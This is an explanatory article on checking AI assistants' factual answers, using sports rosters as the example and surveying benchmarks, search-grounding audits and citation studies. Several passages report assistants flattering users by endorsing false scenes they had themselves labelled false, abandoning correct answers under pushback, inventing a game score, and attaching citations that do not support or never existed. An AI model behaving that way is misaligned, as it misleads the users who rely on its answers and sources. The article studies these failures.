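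Suppose a basketball team has 15 players, and an assistant lists 14 names, of which 12 are right. The list's precision is 12/14, or 0.86, its recall is 12/15, or 0.80, and its F1 is 0.83. Three players are missing, but someone who only counted the names would think that one was, because the list includes two wrong names.

The table compares this list with two extreme ones, for a league of 450 players.

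| List | Names given | Names right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The list above | 14 | 12 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Three famous players only | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Every player in the league | 450 | 15 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

An assistant can get perfect precision on a roster check by naming only the players it is surest of. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) criticizes tests that measure only whether a model's statements have support, because a model can raise its score on them by saying less. Measuring what the model left out requires a complete record. The paper reports a milder effect in weather forecasts, where each record holds only a handful of facts and there is less to omit. An official roster is complete and long enough for omissions to matter.

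F1 counts every name equally, but a plan depends on some players more than others. In a 48-minute basketball game, a team's five players on court share 240 minutes of playing time. Suppose each starter plays 36 minutes and the least-used reserves play four. Omitting three of those reserves from a 15-player roster leaves a list that covers 95% of the playing time, while omitting three starters leaves one that covers 55%. Both lists have a recall of 0.80. A reader who wants to use the answer should weight the names by playing time or, more simply, check the starters separately.

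The reader should also decide before scoring which variants of a name to accept. In *ListQA*, a program pairs each name in the answer with the most similar name in the reference list, and a language model then judges whether the two mean the same thing. "NE Patriots" can therefore match "New England Patriots", while any name without a match counts as wrong. The resulting scores correlated closely with human graders' scores (0.965).

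Each of the 9,045 questions in *ListQA* asks for three to ten items, and about a fifth concern sport. One example asks which American college teams went undefeated between 2000 and 2024. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 of the models that answered without thinking or outside sources, at 36.5 out of 100. It scored 44.5 on plain lists and 24.9 on lists that also needed details about each item. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran supplied the Wikipedia page containing the answer, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 34.6 to 84.7. Most of its errors without the page therefore came from missing or unrecalled facts, although it still scored about 15 points below 100 with the page. Newer models have since replaced both.

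### Asking who is on the team, or whether one player is

A reader can ask "Who is on the team?" or ask "Is X on the team?" about each player. Models usually do better on the second kind of question, even when both require the same information.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, measured the difference between listing and judging without relying on factual knowledge. They showed a model 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "ends in s". The model either listed every word that fit the rule or judged each word separately with a yes or no. Across 240 such tasks, the smallest of the four Qwen2.5 models they tested, with 3 billion weights, had an F1 of 0.26 for listing and 0.60 for judging. The largest, with 72 billion, had 0.48 and 0.77. Larger models did better at both, but all four scored lower on listing than on judging.

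Part of the difficulty is writing the list. The 3-billion-weight model often copied badly, and 42% of the words it wrote in one version of the test were not among the 15. A form with a checkbox for every word removed the need to copy or to decide when to stop, and raised the 14-billion-weight model's F1 from 0.40 to 0.53. That was still well below its F1 of 0.76 for judging.

Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 showed the same gap, scoring 0.67 for listing and 0.93 for judging. With reasoning, it could apply the rule to one word at a time before writing the list, and it scored about 0.98 on both tasks. Models could also avoid the problem by writing the rule as a short program, which selected the right words almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues therefore advise developers to ask models for the rule instead of the list.

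Actual rosters follow no rule, though, because membership depends on contracts and trades. The researchers' synonym test is a closer comparison, since synonyms follow no rule either. In that test, the 72-billion-weight model scored 0.79 for judging synonyms and only 0.19 for listing them. The dictionary used in the test lacks some genuine synonyms, which probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers did not repeat the test with reasoning on. An assistant asked for a roster without web search must also recall the candidates, which the word lists supplied in the researchers' tests.

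Models can overlook items even when given the source. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026) tested eight models on finding evidence in financial documents in several languages. The models recognised individual items with 97–99% accuracy but missed a required item in at least one language in 26.6–41.9% of the groups examined.

Omissions are also hard to find afterwards. Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists of synonyms and asked models to correct them. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights caught 71% and 86%, respectively, of the words that didn't belong, but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing words. The 72-billion-weight model restored 37.5%, partly because it added words freely. It also made an average of more than five unsupported additions to each list that was already complete. A reviewer can look up a wrong name that appears in an answer, but has to think of a missing name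 before looking it up. Knowing the size of the roster can reveal that someone is missing, but not who. A reader who has the official roster can look for each of its names in the answer.

Asking about one player at a time has its own weaknesses. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (Hergert, Berend and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models on more than 60 million questions about whether an item belonged to a set of three or four items printed in the prompt. The models were right 98.6% of the time on average. But Llama-3.3-70B correctly said that "East" was not in the set "Hearts, Clubs, Spades", then got the same question wrong when the last two suits were swapped. False "yes" answers were also more common for an item that had just been removed from the set (1.16%) than for an unrelated one (0.75%). Both rates are low, and the models could see the whole set. Still, a former player resembles a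 removed item more than an unrelated one, so "Is Wilson on the Broncos?" may get a false "yes" more often than a question about someone who never played for the team.

If a reader asks about one player at a time, an assistant that always answers "yes, he's on the team" will be right about every current player. The reader should therefore also ask about players who have left. Even then, the check won't reveal errors about players the reader didn't think to ask about.

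"Who is on the team?" is usually the better question for checking a plan, because an assistant writing a plan has to produce the names itself. It is also the stricter test, so a missing name can mean either that the assistant lacks the fact or that it failed to list it, and the plan would lack that player in both cases. A follow-up in a new conversation can help distinguish the two. If the assistant left out Stidham but can say which club he played for in January 2026, it probably had the fact and failed to use it.

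### How much a pass or a failure is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer rests on correct facts after the reader has seen the result of a check. It requires three numbers, all of them invented here for illustration. Suppose that 70% of an assistant's answers about teams rest on correct facts, meaning that every fact the conclusion needs is right. Suppose that these answers pass the check 95% of the time and the other answers pass it 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the results would be:

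| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All needed facts correct | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| At least one needed fact wrong | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 725 | 275 | 1,000 |

Of the 725 answers that pass, 665 rest on correct facts, so a pass raises the probability from 70% to about 92%. Of the 275 that fail, only 35 do, so a failure lowers it to about 13%. In symbols, with C for "all needed facts are correct",

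P(C | pass) = (0.95 × 0.70) / (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30) ≈ 0.92.

The 20% allows for answers whose error is in a fact the reader did not test. The 5% allows for mistakes in the check itself, such as an ambiguous question, a source from the wrong date, or an assistant that gives a different name in the new conversation than it used in the plan.

An easy test is much less informative. If the reader checks a player who has been at the club for ten years, most answers with errors elsewhere will also pass. If 80% of those answers pass instead of 20%, a pass raises the probability only from 70% to 73%.

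How much a second check adds depends on the fact chosen. If the two results were independent, given whether the needed facts are correct, passing both checks would raise the probability that those facts are correct to about 98%. But errors about one team often share a cause, and if the second check always passes or fails together with the first, the probability stays at 92%. A reader who has checked the quarterback therefore learns more by checking a fact that changed at another time, such as a coach appointed this month, than by checking another player signed in the same week as the quarterback.

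The real values of the three numbers would depend on the assistant, the team and whether web search was on. The 92% is the probability that the facts are right, but advice based on correct facts can still be bad.

### What a result leaves open

Knowing the members of a set and reasoning well about them are separate abilities. *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested both with 1,183 questions that asked for a complete list, such as the 88 officially recognised constellations, and 4,800 multiple-choice questions that required reasoning about those lists. The median list had 12 members, and the sources included the National Basketball Association. Eleven open models had F1 scores of 5 to 37 out of 100 on the listing questions and answered 16% to 44% of the reasoning questions correctly.

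Higher listing scores did not go with higher reasoning accuracy. Mistral-Small-24B had the second-highest listing score, 33.3, but answered only 19.9% of the reasoning questions correctly. Qwen3.5-27B scored 12.2 on listing and had the best reasoning accuracy, 44.2%. Across individual questions, the correlation between the two measures was 0.002, practically zero. That figure pools models with very different strengths, so a relationship could still exist within a single model. A model can also pick the right option sometimes without knowing the whole list.

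The researchers then varied the prompt. Average accuracy on the reasoning questions was 31.9% with the ordinary prompt, 33.9% when the prompt supplied the true list, 34.1% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning without the list, and 46.8% when it did both. The list helped much more when the models also reasoned step by step, but on average they still got more than half of the questions wrong. Similarly, an assistant that names Nix correctly could still misjudge which throws suit him.

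A failed roster check does not always weaken the plan. If the assistant gets a reserve lineman's club wrong but the plan never mentions him, the error does not affect the plan's argument. It is still a reason to check the other names, which may come from the same outdated information.

Asking for the roster first can change the answer that follows, since the list becomes part of the model's later input. In *KnowledgeBerg*, asking models to list the relevant items before choosing an option raised average accuracy from 31.9% to 33.3%. A wrong list, like any other early error, could make later answers worse. To check how reliable an existing answer is, a reader should therefore ask the test question in a separate conversation, with the same model and search setting. A reader who wants a better plan should make the correction in the original conversation, where it can influence the next version.

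A correction works best when it contains the answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) studied 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, got wrong both at first and when asked to reconsider. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75–95% of these errors, depending on the wording. Asking once more fixed one, and starting a new chat fixed none. The new chat was unlikely to help because Tran had set the model to pick the most probable token every time, so it would tend to repeat its first answer.

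Tran also gave four small and medium-sized models a sentence from a source document instead of the bare answer. Sentences that contained the answer corrected 67–76% of such persistent errors, while sentences without it corrected at most 12% and could also make models abandon correct answers. For the Denver plan, pasting the dated roster entry that names Nix would probably work better than pasting a general article about the Broncos.

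The reader should then ask for a new plan, because replacing "Wilson" with "Nix" would leave in the long passes that were chosen to suit Wilson's strengths.

### Why "Are you sure?" does not replace a source

Asking an assistant whether it is sure takes less effort than looking up a roster, but the assistant can respond by changing a right answer or defending a wrong one. A team led by the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how models react when a user persists with a doubtful claim.

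*What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) starts with 1,000 popular films. After some ordinary conversation about a film, the researchers asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference". They estimate that 11.6% of the films contain such a reference, but the 12 models they tested confirmed one in 40.9% of films on average. When the researchers insisted that they meant an explicit reference, the total rose to 53.3%. It rose from 46.1% to 67.9% for GPT-5 and from 7.8% to 9.2% for Claude Opus 4.

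The main experiment tested whether models would accept statements that they themselves had labeled as false. It had three stages:

1. For each film, the model wrote two true statements and two false ones.
2. The model received the same statements without the labels and marked each as true, false or "I don't know".
3. In a conversation about the film, the user described the two false statements as favourite scenes.

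In the second stage, the five models classified their own statements about films correctly 92–99% of the time, excluding "I don't know" responses. In the third, DeepSeek accepted 64.6% of its own false statements and Gemini 58.7%, compared with 13.3% for GPT and 11.2% for Grok. Claude accepted very few. When one user chose an invented scene from the Indian film *3 Idiots*, Gemini called it "a fantastic choice" and explained why the scene was so satisfying. Most of the statements that models wrongly accepted were ones they had marked as false in the second stage, so lack of knowledge cannot explain most of these failures.

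The researchers did not check every statement against the films, so some "false" statements may have been true, and a model would have been right to accept those. The models date from 2025, and RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* notes that the web versions of these assistants may behave differently from those tested. Results also varied widely between models, so a reader cannot assume that a particular assistant will accept a false statement.

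In the RIT study, the user suggested something false, whereas "Are you sure?" suggests nothing. Tran tested a challenge that also offered no alternative answer, replying "I think that's wrong" to each of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 200 trivia questions. The number of right answers fell from 119 to 60, as the model changed 71 right answers to wrong ones and only 12 wrong answers to right ones. Tran cites an earlier experiment by Laban and colleagues in which "Are you sure?" itself lowered accuracy.

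Tran varied the user's reply while keeping the 200 first answers the same:

| User's reply | Wrong answers put right (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again, and says to change the answer only if sure it was wrong | 0 | 5 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| States a plausible wrong answer | 1 | 77 |

The model mostly followed whatever answer the user supplied, true or false. A fan who "corrects" Nix to Wilson could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Larger models may do this less, but the wording of the user's challenge affects them too. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization (2026)* used 11 challenges, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately", and found that models gave in more often to the more aggressive ones.

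Inviting the assistant to abstain did not separate right answers from wrong ones well either. When Tran told the model to reply "ABSTAIN" if it was not confident, it abstained on 94% of the persistent errors, but also on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly twice. The journalists' reminder to Copilot that Wilson had left Denver was more useful than pressure because it contained a fact they could have confirmed on the league's website.

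## Does web search keep answers grounded?

An assistant with web search can fetch this week's roster and answer from it, even if its training data ended a year ago. Search greatly improves answers about recent events. But the assistant has to decide to search, find a suitable page and use it properly, and it can fail at any of these steps.

### The stages of a search

Suppose a fan asked an assistant in January 2026, "Who is Denver's quarterback?" The table lists six stages in answering that question, with an invented example of an error at each.

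| Stage | What happens | Possible error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to search | The system judges whether the question needs web pages | It skips a search it needed | The question looks easy, so the model answers "Russell Wilson" from its weights |
| Query | The model turns the question into search terms | The terms are vague or contain a mistake | It searches for "Broncos quarterback Wilson" because the user mentioned him earlier |
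| Ranking | A search engine orders the pages it finds | An unsuitable page comes first | A squad page from October 2023 ranks above the club's current roster |
| Reading | The model receives text from some of the pages | It misunderstands the text | It takes a list of past starters for the current squad |
| Answer | The model writes its reply | It departs from the page | The page names Bo Nix, but the model writes "Wilson" |
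| Citation | The system attaches links to statements | A linked page does not support the statement | The reply correctly names Nix but links to a page about the stadium |

Later stages rarely correct an early error. If the old squad page comes first in the results and the model reads nothing else, it can report the page accurately and link to it but still give the fan the wrong name. The reply would look well grounded because the linked page does list Wilson. An assistant can reduce this risk by including the date in its query, opening several pages and checking how old each one is.

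Assistants have made such errors with real questions. In the 2025 study by DW and 21 other public broadcasters, Copilot was asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections and described the 2024 vote, although Portugal had voted again the month before. In another reply, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death. The second error happened at a later stage, because the reply already contained the fact that should have changed the answer.

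### A test on same-day news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on news that was usually less than a day old. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected articles from six regional BBC News services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 five-option multiple-choice questions for each region. One question asked which city had hosted the second round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. Each chatbot answered all 2,100 questions with web search on, for a total of 12,600 responses.

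| Chatbot | Right answers | Responses with at least one link |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% |

The best systems on RealTimeQA, an earlier test of current news, scored about 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024. The comparison is loose because that test used weekly news quizzes. Gemini 3 Flash's lead over Grok 4 also means little, since Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and may have phrased them in a way that favored it.

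To measure how much search contributed, the researchers repeated the questions from the American and Canadian service with search turned off. Accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 per day, out of 25 questions. Even the lower scores overstate what the models knew, because a random guess is right one time in five. If a model knew some answers and guessed at random on the rest, a score of 57% would mean it knew about 46% of the answers.

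Three AI models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers into eight types. One of the three, Gemini 3 Pro, was also among the chatbots tested. The most common type, at 38.8%, was retrieval failure, in which the chatbot found too little relevant material or none. The second, at 32.7%, was source divergence, in which the chatbot answered from a page that was on the right topic but gave different details. Finding no page about Denver's quarterbacks would be a retrieval failure, and relying on the 2023 squad page would be source divergence.

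Errors after retrieval were less common. Chatbots misread a correct source in 3.3% of the errors and overrode what they had retrieved in 8.2%, though Gemini 3 Pro did the latter in 21.2% of its errors. Another 9.2% were badly formatted answers that the scoring program could not read, so they are not evidence about factual accuracy. Outdated information and confused dates made up only 1.8%, but the researchers think many more such errors were counted as source divergence.

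These shares are approximate because all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. The model writes the search query and often chooses which results to use, so the search engine was not necessarily at fault in all of the 71.5% of cases classed as retrieval errors. A better model could prevent some of them.

Other evidence also suggests that finding the right text is the harder part. In Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, researchers gave models relevant summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The best setup reached an F1 score of 0.90 in judging claims, up from 0.27 without the summaries. Some summaries probably contained the verdict on the claim being judged, which would make the task much easier than ordinary research.

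#### What counted as a wrong answer

The BBC article was the answer key, so a chatbot could lose a point for a defensible answer. One question in Hindi was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but a chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%. In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Suzgun and his co-author James Zou use this as an example of source divergence, in which the chatbot relies on a different source from the answer key. We can't tell from this example which source was right.

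Suzgun and colleagues call an answer "smart wrong" when it is incorrect but agrees with the page the chatbot consulted. This problem is less likely with a roster question, because the official list determines the correct answer.

#### The weaker results in Hindi

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9–91.3% in the other five regions. The models wrote and reasoned well in Hindi, but they often found no Hindi article and relied on English pages. For questions in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

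Two features of the study probably widened the gap. The researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English pages. The BBC's Hindi service also publishes more local, transport and education stories, which were harder for chatbots in every region. But Hindi still trailed when the researchers compared questions on the same topic. A similar problem could affect a fan who asks about a small club that only the local-language press covers.

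#### Answers without options

To check how much the multiple-choice format had helped, the researchers also asked the questions for 6 April 2026 on that day both with and without the five options. Without the options, accuracy fell from 86.9% to 70–71%, depending on which of three AI judges graded the answers. It fell by 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4 and 22 for GPT-4o mini, but the chatbots' ranking stayed the same.

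Answer options help because one of them is correct and because they show how exact the answer has to be. A fan who asks "Who is Denver's quarterback?" gets neither benefit, so the lower figure is the better guide to ordinary use. But that figure covers a single day, and its questions still stated the date and asked about one precise detail, which many users' questions don't.

### When the question contains a mistake

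Assistants that answer without search often accept a false premise in a question. Search should make the mistake easier to catch, since the assistant can compare the question with current pages. Suzgun and colleagues tested this by changing one detail in questions about real news events, such as who had said something or when it happened. They asked four chatbots 100 of these questions each. The same chatbots had scored 88–96% on unaltered questions.

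| Chatbot | Flagged or corrected the false detail | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 did barely better than random guessing, which would score about 17% on these six-option questions. It failed to challenge the false detail in 64% of its responses. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that a model can treat the user's version of events as true and then search for material that fits it. If a fan asks how Russell Wilson played in Denver's last game, the assistant may search for "Russell Wilson Broncos". The results would be mostly about Wilson's time in Denver and might not mention that he had left.

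Noticing the mistake and choosing the right answer were partly separate. Claude flagged the false detail in 78 cases but was right in only 46, so at least 32 times it noticed the mistake and still chose a wrong option. Grok was right at least 11 times without flagging anything. The researchers attribute Grok's result to its strong retrieval, which often found the true facts whether or not the model commented on the question. They think Claude often recognised the deception but then failed to find the correct alternative or picked the wrong option anyway.

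The scoring may explain part of the gap. The sample questions include the option "Insufficient information to answer", and the paper treats abstaining as the right answer. One question asked what percentage of a policy plan the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported 53%, but the figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot that pointed out the wrong name and then chose 53% would be scored as noticing the mistake but answering wrongly. Many users would find that reply more helpful than a refusal.

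A free-text reply can both correct the question and answer it, for example by saying that Nix, not Wilson, played for Denver and then describing how Nix did. The test did not allow for such replies, so Claude's 46% may understate how useful its responses were. This applies much less to GPT-5, which usually did not mention the false detail at all. The researchers describe the test as a probe of the chatbots' limits, since they wrote the questions to mislead and used only English questions from four days.

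### Why other studies report more errors

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, published in May 2026, is much less favourable. Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI models, put 3,136 prompts about politics, the economy, health and other subjects to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. It found at least one factual error in about 30% of the responses. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Many errors were small but precise, such as a share price that was off by a few dollars. In one response, Claude attributed quotations from Adelita Grijalva to Representative Raul Grijalva, who had died months earlier.

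Forum AI found that 90% of responses about the American midterm elections were flawed, with flaws including factual errors, a clear partisan lean and links to foreign state-controlled media. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the responses had a factual error, so more than half failed only because of bias or the choice of sources. AI judges graded the responses and agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. The 14% disagreement rate is higher than ChatGPT's entire error rate, so the exact percentages depend heavily on the judges.

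The broadcasters' study instead had journalists grade 2,709 responses for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising. The responses were collected in May and June 2025 from the free versions of four assistants. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 45% of responses had at least one significant problem and 20% had a major problem with accuracy. When minor problems are included, 81% had at least one problem, according to the full report by DW and the other broadcasters.

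Starting in February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims the charity was about to check, then asked again after publishing an article on each claim. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. Full Fact doesn't say how many answers it collected, so the error rate is unknown. Some of the 39 entries cover several models, and more than 30 concern images or videos, which are harder to check than a name.

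Publishing the right answer did not always correct the assistants. All the models that had accepted a fake picture of an aircraft window changed their answers after Full Fact's article appeared, but two Gemini models continued to describe an AI-generated picture of Earth as real. Grok's updated answer withdrew a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani but wrongly claimed that he was not the mayor of New York, which is the kind of error a roster check can catch.

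Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI also objected that the test did not reflect the ordinary ChatGPT product, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Suzgun and colleagues also used developer interfaces, so the objection about developer access applies to their favourable results too.

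The table puts the main figures side by side.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford audit, multiple choice | A wrong option | 12% |
| Stanford audit, no options, one day | An answer that differed in meaning from the key | 29–30% |
| Stanford audit, false premises | A wrong option | 30–81%, depending on the chatbot |
| NewsBench, all subjects | At least one factual error anywhere in the response | 30% |
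| NewsBench, elections | A factual error, partisan lean or state-controlled source | 90% |
| Broadcasters' study, accuracy only | A significant problem | 20% |
| Broadcasters' study, all criteria | At least one significant problem | 45% |

Much of the difference comes from how many statements each grade covers. The Stanford audit graded one fact per question, while Forum AI failed a whole response for a single false statement. A long response contains many statements, each with a small chance of error, so an assistant could do very well on the first kind of test and badly on the second with the same accuracy per statement.

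Results also depend on the questions asked. In the broadcasters' study, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" Assistants struggled most with changing death tolls, complicated timelines and disputed opinions. "Who is on the roster?" is closer to the World Cup question, so studies of political news probably overstate the error rate for a single roster fact.

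The studies rank the assistants differently. GPT-5 was the least accurate of the five newer models in the Stanford audit, but ChatGPT was the most accurate by far in Forum AI's test. The results don't contradict each other, because Forum AI tested a later version, GPT-5.5, and used different questions. But a fan can't use either ranking to decide which assistant to trust about a roster.

#### Signs of improvement

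The BBC had run a smaller version of the broadcasters' study six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of BBC responses with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. Their methods differed slightly, and the second round included only 237 BBC responses. The EBU said in October 2025 that it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures, which suggests that no newer round had appeared.

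Answering more questions can also produce more errors. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, reported in September 2025 that ten chatbots repeated false claims about controversial news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year before. Over the same year, as the chatbots adopted live web search, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero. Some of the answers that replaced refusals were evidently wrong, so the higher error rate does not necessarily mean the chatbots became less accurate on the questions they were already answering.

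A more recent test had a better result. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia (Huo 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The chatbots debunked most of the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. States United's *AI and Elections* also found accuracy improving before the 2026 midterms, although ChatGPT and Google's AI still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common questions from voters.

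Full Fact later began a regular benchmark. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The models answered many accurately, and none repeated the main falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes presented old information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure. Some also gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when its four nations had different rules.

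Outdated answers therefore still appear in newer tests, but their current frequency is uncertain. The failure rates in the table come from models available in 2025 and the first half of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which may search more often and read more pages. Those changes would probably reduce the retrieval errors that dominated the Stanford audit.

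### Do the links support the answer?

Late in the 2025 season, a Google app showed an AI-generated post announcing that the Philadelphia Eagles had beaten the Washington Commanders 27–17 and won their division, before the game had even started. The post described Jalen Hurts throwing for more than 200 yards and Saquon Barkley scoring a key touchdown. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google app hiccup jumps the gun before the Eagles-Commanders game*, the post linked to an accurate preview by 6abc, a local television station. In the preview, the station noted that the Eagles could become the first team since 2004 to win the division twice in a row.

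The link led to a real, current and relevant page, so the search had worked. The error came afterwards, when the system wrote about a possible win as if it had happened and added details that no source could have contained. Fans noticed because they knew when the game would start. A false score from a game played the previous week would have been much harder to spot.

The broadcasters found many links that did not support the text beside them. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called these "ceremonial citations" because they only make an answer look well researched. ChatGPT, for example, cited the Wikipedia article about Yle for its statement that Francis was elected pope in March 2013. Perplexity listed nine pages under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico but referred to only three. The other six included a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak. Several assistants also linked to pages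 that had never existed.

Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its responses, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The journalists' questions may have contributed, because they asked each assistant to use the journalists' own broadcaster's material where possible. In 54% of its responses, Gemini made a sourcing claim that was wrong or impossible to verify, such as "according to CBC News" above a list of pages from other organisations. Users who don't ask for a particular source might see fewer of these claims. But 42% of Gemini's responses had no direct link for the user to check.

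#### Measuring citation support

A simple measure is the share of linked statements that the linked page supports. If an answer has ten linked statements and the pages support seven of them, its score is 0.7. The score depends on what the judge accepts as support, and it leaves out statements without links. A second measure therefore tracks how much of the relevant evidence the answer cites.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) applies both measures to a research agent small enough to run on a personal device. Linked pages supported only 45% of the agent's cited statements, which rose to 58% when the model could see more of each page's text. Giving the agent the correct sources did not raise the share further, so the amount of text it could read mattered more than which pages it had. The agent also cited only about 40% of the relevant evidence, and seeing more of each page did not increase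 that share. A model with about 4 billion weights is far weaker than the leading assistants, so these percentages don't describe them.

Larger systems have shown the same weakness in difficult subjects. Suzgun and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that 30–50% of individual statements in medical answers may lack adequate support from their sources. The same year, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and judged all of them bad at citing news.

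An assistant's statement may be grounded in its search results even when no link supports it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) split assistants' responses into single claims and compared each with the pages that the assistant had cited or found. Cited pages supported most of the grounded claims, but a substantial number were supported only by search results that the assistant never linked. For ChatGPT, those claims scored almost as high for factuality (3.33) as claims supported by the link beside them (3.47). An assistant may therefore read the current roster and name the right player but link to a different page, which makes the correct answer hard to verify.

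How often an assistant includes links is no guide to its accuracy either. In the Stanford audit, GPT-5 included a link in 97.8% of its responses and got 85.0% right, while Gemini 3 Pro included one in 84.7% and got 93.7% right. Across the six chatbots, the two rankings were weakly correlated (0.31), and six is too few to distinguish that from chance. Law and business also affect which pages an assistant links to. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses and Claude never did, probably because the BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site and some companies comply more strictly than others.

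Forum AI goes further and claims that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden errors. Its published figures only weakly support this. Claude had the best average score for source quality and made errors in 41% of its responses, but Grok made slightly more. With only four chatbots, the pattern could reflect how one of them writes. Longer, more detailed answers also tend to contain more links and more chances for error.

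Readers can catch many of these errors by opening the link, looking for the sentence that supports the claim and checking the page's date. For the Eagles post, the first paragraph of the preview would probably have been enough. But Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. For a roster, it is often quicker to go straight to the club's page.

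## How do benchmarks measure factual recall and grounding?

A roster check compares one answer with one record. To compare many models on thousands of facts, developers and independent testers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key and a scoring rule. A factuality benchmark can test what a model recalls from its weights, what it finds with a search engine, or whether it keeps to a supplied document.

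*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) presents four benchmarks from Google that cover all three abilities, plus questions about images. Each score below is the percentage of responses that passed, and the overall score is the plain average of the four.

| Model | Closed-book | With search | Supplied document | Images | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 68.8 |
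| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 54.7 | 25.7 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 | 58.3 | 41.5 | 45.9 |

The overall score averages over large differences between tasks. GPT-5 mini answered only 16.0% of the closed-book questions correctly, but with a search engine it did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest score of the 15 tested models for keeping to a document. Someone choosing an assistant to answer roster questions would learn more from the search scores than from the average.

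The image questions were the hardest. One showed a locomotive and asked what year it was introduced. A response passed only if it covered the essential facts and contradicted no known facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7% of its responses and avoided contradictions in 58.8%, but did both in only 46.9%.

### Recall without search

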